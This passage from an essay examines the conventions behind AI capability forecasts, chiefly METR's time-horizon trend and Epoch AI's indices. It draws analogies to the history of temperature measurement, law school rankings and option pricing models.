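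Nobody can observe AI ability directly either, so Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores by assuming that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. METR infers a time horizon by assuming that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans need for it. Whether AI progress is steady or accelerating depends on such assumptions, as does whether the object warms steadily.

The NYU notes list four attitudes to the disagreement between types of thermometer. One can say that each type defines its own kind of temperature, pick any type as the standard, pick the type that makes the laws of heat simplest, or insist that only one type can be correct. People who trust METR's chart because its points form a straight line are close to choosing the standard that gives the simplest law. That can be sensible, but a simple law isn't evidence that the standard is the true one.

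Physicists made progress without settling the philosophical question. In Chang's account, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested in the 1840s only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which didn't require knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better.

Costa's comparison of METR's two task suites works as a test of this kind. A doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to somewhat more than a doubling on the new one. This suggests that METR's measure depends on the choice of tasks, which makes it more like the mercury thermometers than the air ones, though seven systems are too few to be sure.

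Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. In The HPS Podcast's summary, researchers start from an imperfect position instead of a solid foundation, then use their results to correct the starting point. Nguyen and Fithian's discovery of the flat stretch in task difficulty is a good example, because they needed METR's scale to find a fault in it.

Iteration can also go on for a long time without a firm result. In the 18th century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. Critics rejected his method, but the NYU notes quote Chang's verdict that the critics' own standards were just as poorly established: "Their main strength was in their agreement with each other." Agreement between methods is good evidence when they could have gone wrong in different ways. Agreement between Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon is weaker evidence,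 since both moved toward long programming and reasoning problems at about the same time.

A temperature scale may also turn out to work for some materials and not others. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a discussion of Chang's book, calls this the really unlucky case, in which people have to rethink temperature altogether. Time horizons already fail in this way on questions about videos.

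### Measures that change what they measure

People react to being measured, whereas a thermometer barely affects the temperature of a kiln. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how law schools responded to being ranked by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Some schools moved applicants with lower test scores into part-time programs, which the ranking ignored at the time. Some hired their own graduates temporarily to raise their employment figures. The ranking also put pressure on schools with different aims to pursue the same things, which made them more alike.

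Financial models can have a similar effect. An option is the right to buy or sell something at a set price up to a given date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a theory of what options should cost, and the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, examines how such an authoritative theory affected the market it described. An earlier article by Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argues that prices came to fit the theory because the market changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, and because traders used it to find options that were too cheap or too expensive. On this account, the theory's success did not come from discovering patterns that already existed. Nicolas Brisset's reply to that article dates this success to between 1973 and 1987.

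The fit got worse after the stock market crash of October 1987. Using a model can also undermine it. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, distinguishes this from an ordinary failure, in which prices simply don't follow the model. A model is counterperformative if traders' use of it produces events that its assumptions rule out.

Publishing AI trends could change AI in any of these ways. A developer that trains on tasks like METR's could raise its models' time horizons without improving them at other work, as a law school can raise its ranking by changing whom it admits. If every company aims at the same long programming tasks, their models may also become more alike. A single line through all of them would then be better justified than when METR first drew it, just as the options market came to fit the theory. Forecasts based on the chart could also persuade governments to slow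 AI down, and the predicted growth would then stop partly because people had believed the forecasts.

Little evidence exists so far on how large these effects are. METR's chart can't have caused the original trend, because METR published the chart after the models on it had come out. The chart could have caused at least part of the growth since March 2025. To find out, a researcher could compare models' gains on tasks like METR's with their gains on equally long tasks that no well-known benchmark covers.

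### Three views of the conventions

The most critical view is that convention has replaced argument. Critics of the time horizon point out that tasks can be hard in different ways. Settling a border dispute, copying out a long manuscript and finding a new law of physics might each take a year, but they require different abilities. Nobody explains why one scientist achieves more than another by the length of the tasks each can finish. The critics also doubt that tidy tasks with checkable answers represent harder work. Progress on simple tasks can predict when much more advanced abilities will arrive only if both are on one continuum. The critics say METR has not established this, and that readers assume it because they see a trend line.

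*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives this worry a formal basis. In the representational theory of measurement, a scale assigns numbers to things so that relations between the numbers match relations between the things. Length meets this condition because the number for two rods laid end to end is the sum of the numbers for each rod. For AI, the theory would require an observable relation of one system being "at least as capable as" another. That relation would have to be transitive, so if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. Perrier argues that AI evaluators rarely check such conditions, and that what counts as capability depends on the operations and scales they choose.

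Part of the critics' case is too strong. AI systems have different limits from people, so a measure could be useful for AI even if it explained nothing about human talent. Researchers also predicted for years how pretraining loss would fall as models grew, without a full theory of why it does. METR has some evidence against the narrower charge that its trend exists only on tidy tasks, because its original paper found similar trends on the messier and the less messy tasks. But of the 16 features of messy work in the paper, the average task had only 3.2 and none had more than eight. METR thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. The result supports extending the trend to slightly messier work, but METR had no tasks as messy as the work where the critics' objection matters most.

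A more favorable view is that the conventions are themselves arguments, which METR and Epoch AI state, defend, test and revise. Thomas Kwa's January note for METR supports this view. Kwa calls the choices about human times "judgement calls" and gives a reason for each. Because tasks and human baselines are expensive, the team "did the least work we could to establish a sufficiently robust result". Kwa also reports evidence against the measure, including the SWE-Lancer result, which remains unexplained. The note adds that Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, so METR isn't claiming that one trend line covers everything. Chang's history also supports this view, since anyone who demanded a full justification before the first measurement would never have built a thermometer.

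Most of METR's reasons for grouping systems together concern how to measure them consistently, which doesn't establish that the systems belong together. Two things can be measured accurately in the same unit even when measurements of one don't help predict how the other will change. Showing that the systems belong together takes a further argument, such as Pachocki's claim that every language model is an attempt at the same thing, predicting text.

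The most practical view is that a convention is harmless if every reasonable alternative gives the same forecast. A weather forecast, for example, is the same in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A modest error in GPT-2's time horizon is similarly harmless because it hardly changes the slope of the long-run trend. This view avoids long disputes about what ability really is and helps critics see which choices deserve their attention.

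Testing a choice by checking whether reasonable alternatives give the same forecast has two weaknesses. First, a choice can be harmless for one forecast but not for another. For example, it might not affect the predicted growth rate but still change the date when AI is predicted to reach a given level. Second, someone has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, and that can revive the original disagreement.

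### Four conventions under test

These views conflict only if one of them has to be true of every convention. Each convention can be tested separately by asking whether anyone gave a reason for it, whether a reasonable alternative would change the forecast, and whether any result could have led people to drop it. If nobody explained a choice, it affects the forecast, and no result could overturn it, then convention has replaced argument. The verdicts that follow are inferences from the published evidence, and METR and Epoch AI might dispute them.

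Epoch AI's decision to raise the threshold for notable models from 1,000 citations to 5,000 does worst on the first question. Its changelog doesn't record the change, explain it or compare the growth rates under the two rules. The effect on forecasts is uncertain. In the earlier ten-year example, the doubling time moved from 6 months to 5.6 or 6.5. Over the next five years, compute would grow about 1,700-fold or 600-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The actual effect could be much smaller, because models can qualify as notable in other ways. Anyone with the database could refit the trend under both rules, so a result could overturn the choice. Until someone publishes that comparison, the higher threshold rests on convention rather than argument, though perhaps without much harm.

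METR uses only successful attempts to estimate how long tasks take humans, and it gave a reason for leaving out failed ones. ErnestScribbler found that counting failures lengthens the time horizons but hardly changes the doubling time. At seven months per doubling, the longer horizons would move the date of any given horizon two and a half to four months earlier. If counting failures had lengthened the times for hard tasks much more than for easy ones, the doubling time would have changed, and METR would have had a strong reason to count them. On this evidence, the convention is well defended and nearly harmless.

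Even so, the verdict depends on which alternatives count as reasonable. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also used the failed attempts, and its doubling time was less than a third of METR's. It is better to regard that essay's horizon as a different quantity, since it tracks when models become more reliable than people, while METR's tracks how long a task models can do at a fixed success rate. Someone who instead regards it as another way of treating the same failures will conclude that the convention matters enormously. Choosing between these views requires judging whether the two measures are of the same kind, which can't be settled by calculation.

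The starting year chosen for the trend line changes the forecast. In January, METR published doubling times for lines starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024, so the November result was a fair test of them. That result favors the 2023 line, but not decisively. According to Kwa's note for METR, the error in a single horizon has usually been about a factor of two in each direction. The other two lines missed by only slightly more than that.

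The usual argument for dropping older models is the arrival of reasoning training. The November result gives that argument little support, because the most accurate line began in 2023, well before the first reasoning models, and the line that began closest to them overshot. Another year of results should be more informative. From Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the 2019 line reaches about 70 hours by November 2027, and the 2024 line reaches almost 1,600 hours. A factor of two is too small to hide that difference, provided METR has tasks long enough to measure it. The convention therefore has a stated reason and large consequences, and future results could overturn it.

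Both sides have given reasons in the choice between loss and a capability index. Pachocki has defended loss as a measure, and Kaplan has explained what it misses. The choice also matters for forecasting, because of the two, only loss shows a sharp acceleration at OpenAI in 2026.

It is less clear what result would change either side's mind. Pachocki holds that later techniques mostly harness the intelligence a model already has. Someone who agrees can explain both of the following results, so neither tests the view. If an index rises while loss stays flat, they can say that developers harnessed more of that intelligence. If loss falls while the index keeps rising at its old pace, they can say that developers haven't harnessed the added intelligence yet.

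METR's hypothesis that ability depends on both text prediction and the use of extra output tokens is easier to test. Researchers could give old and new OpenAI models the same problems twice, once allowing a long answer and once leaving almost no room to reason. If the hypothesis is right, scores under the tight limit should improve faster in 2026, as loss does, while scores with long answers should stay on their steadier trend. If the tight-limit scores don't improve faster, forecasters would have good reason to give the recent fall in loss less weight.

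### The analogy inside the trend

Forecasters who extend AI's own trends to avoid historical comparisons still rely on an analogy. An argument by analogy infers that things alike in some known respects are alike in another. Someone who extends METR's trend line infers that, because the leading models of 2019 to 2026 were alike in some respects, those of 2030 will continue the trend. Nobody has measured the models of 2030, so treating them as similar is a judgment.

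The trend still has advantages over the historical comparison. It contains many more cases, all measured in the same unit, though they are far from independent. Results also soon show whether the analogy was good. METR's January trend lines had their first test within ten months, while a comparison of AI with the industrial revolution may take decades to test. The trend is much better evidence for forecasts about the next year or so.

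That advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Forecasting one more doubling from 40 hours only assumes that the next models will be much like the last ones. A working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings away, and people who do a year's work learn as they go, consult colleagues and change the goal. METR's self-contained tasks hardly test any of this, including the learning on the job that Dwarkesh Patel found missing from AI models in 2025. A forecaster looking that far ahead relies on a similarity that has been tested little more than the similarity between AI and the steam engine.

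Forecasters can't avoid the analogy, but they can state what it assumes. One might write that the line should hold as long as developers keep improving models by the same methods and the tasks stay self-contained. Others would then know what to watch for. If every new point landed on the line and models reached a 200-hour horizon on METR's tasks, but they still failed at 40-hour projects that involve other people, the forecaster would have to stop using the line to predict when AI will replace a research team.
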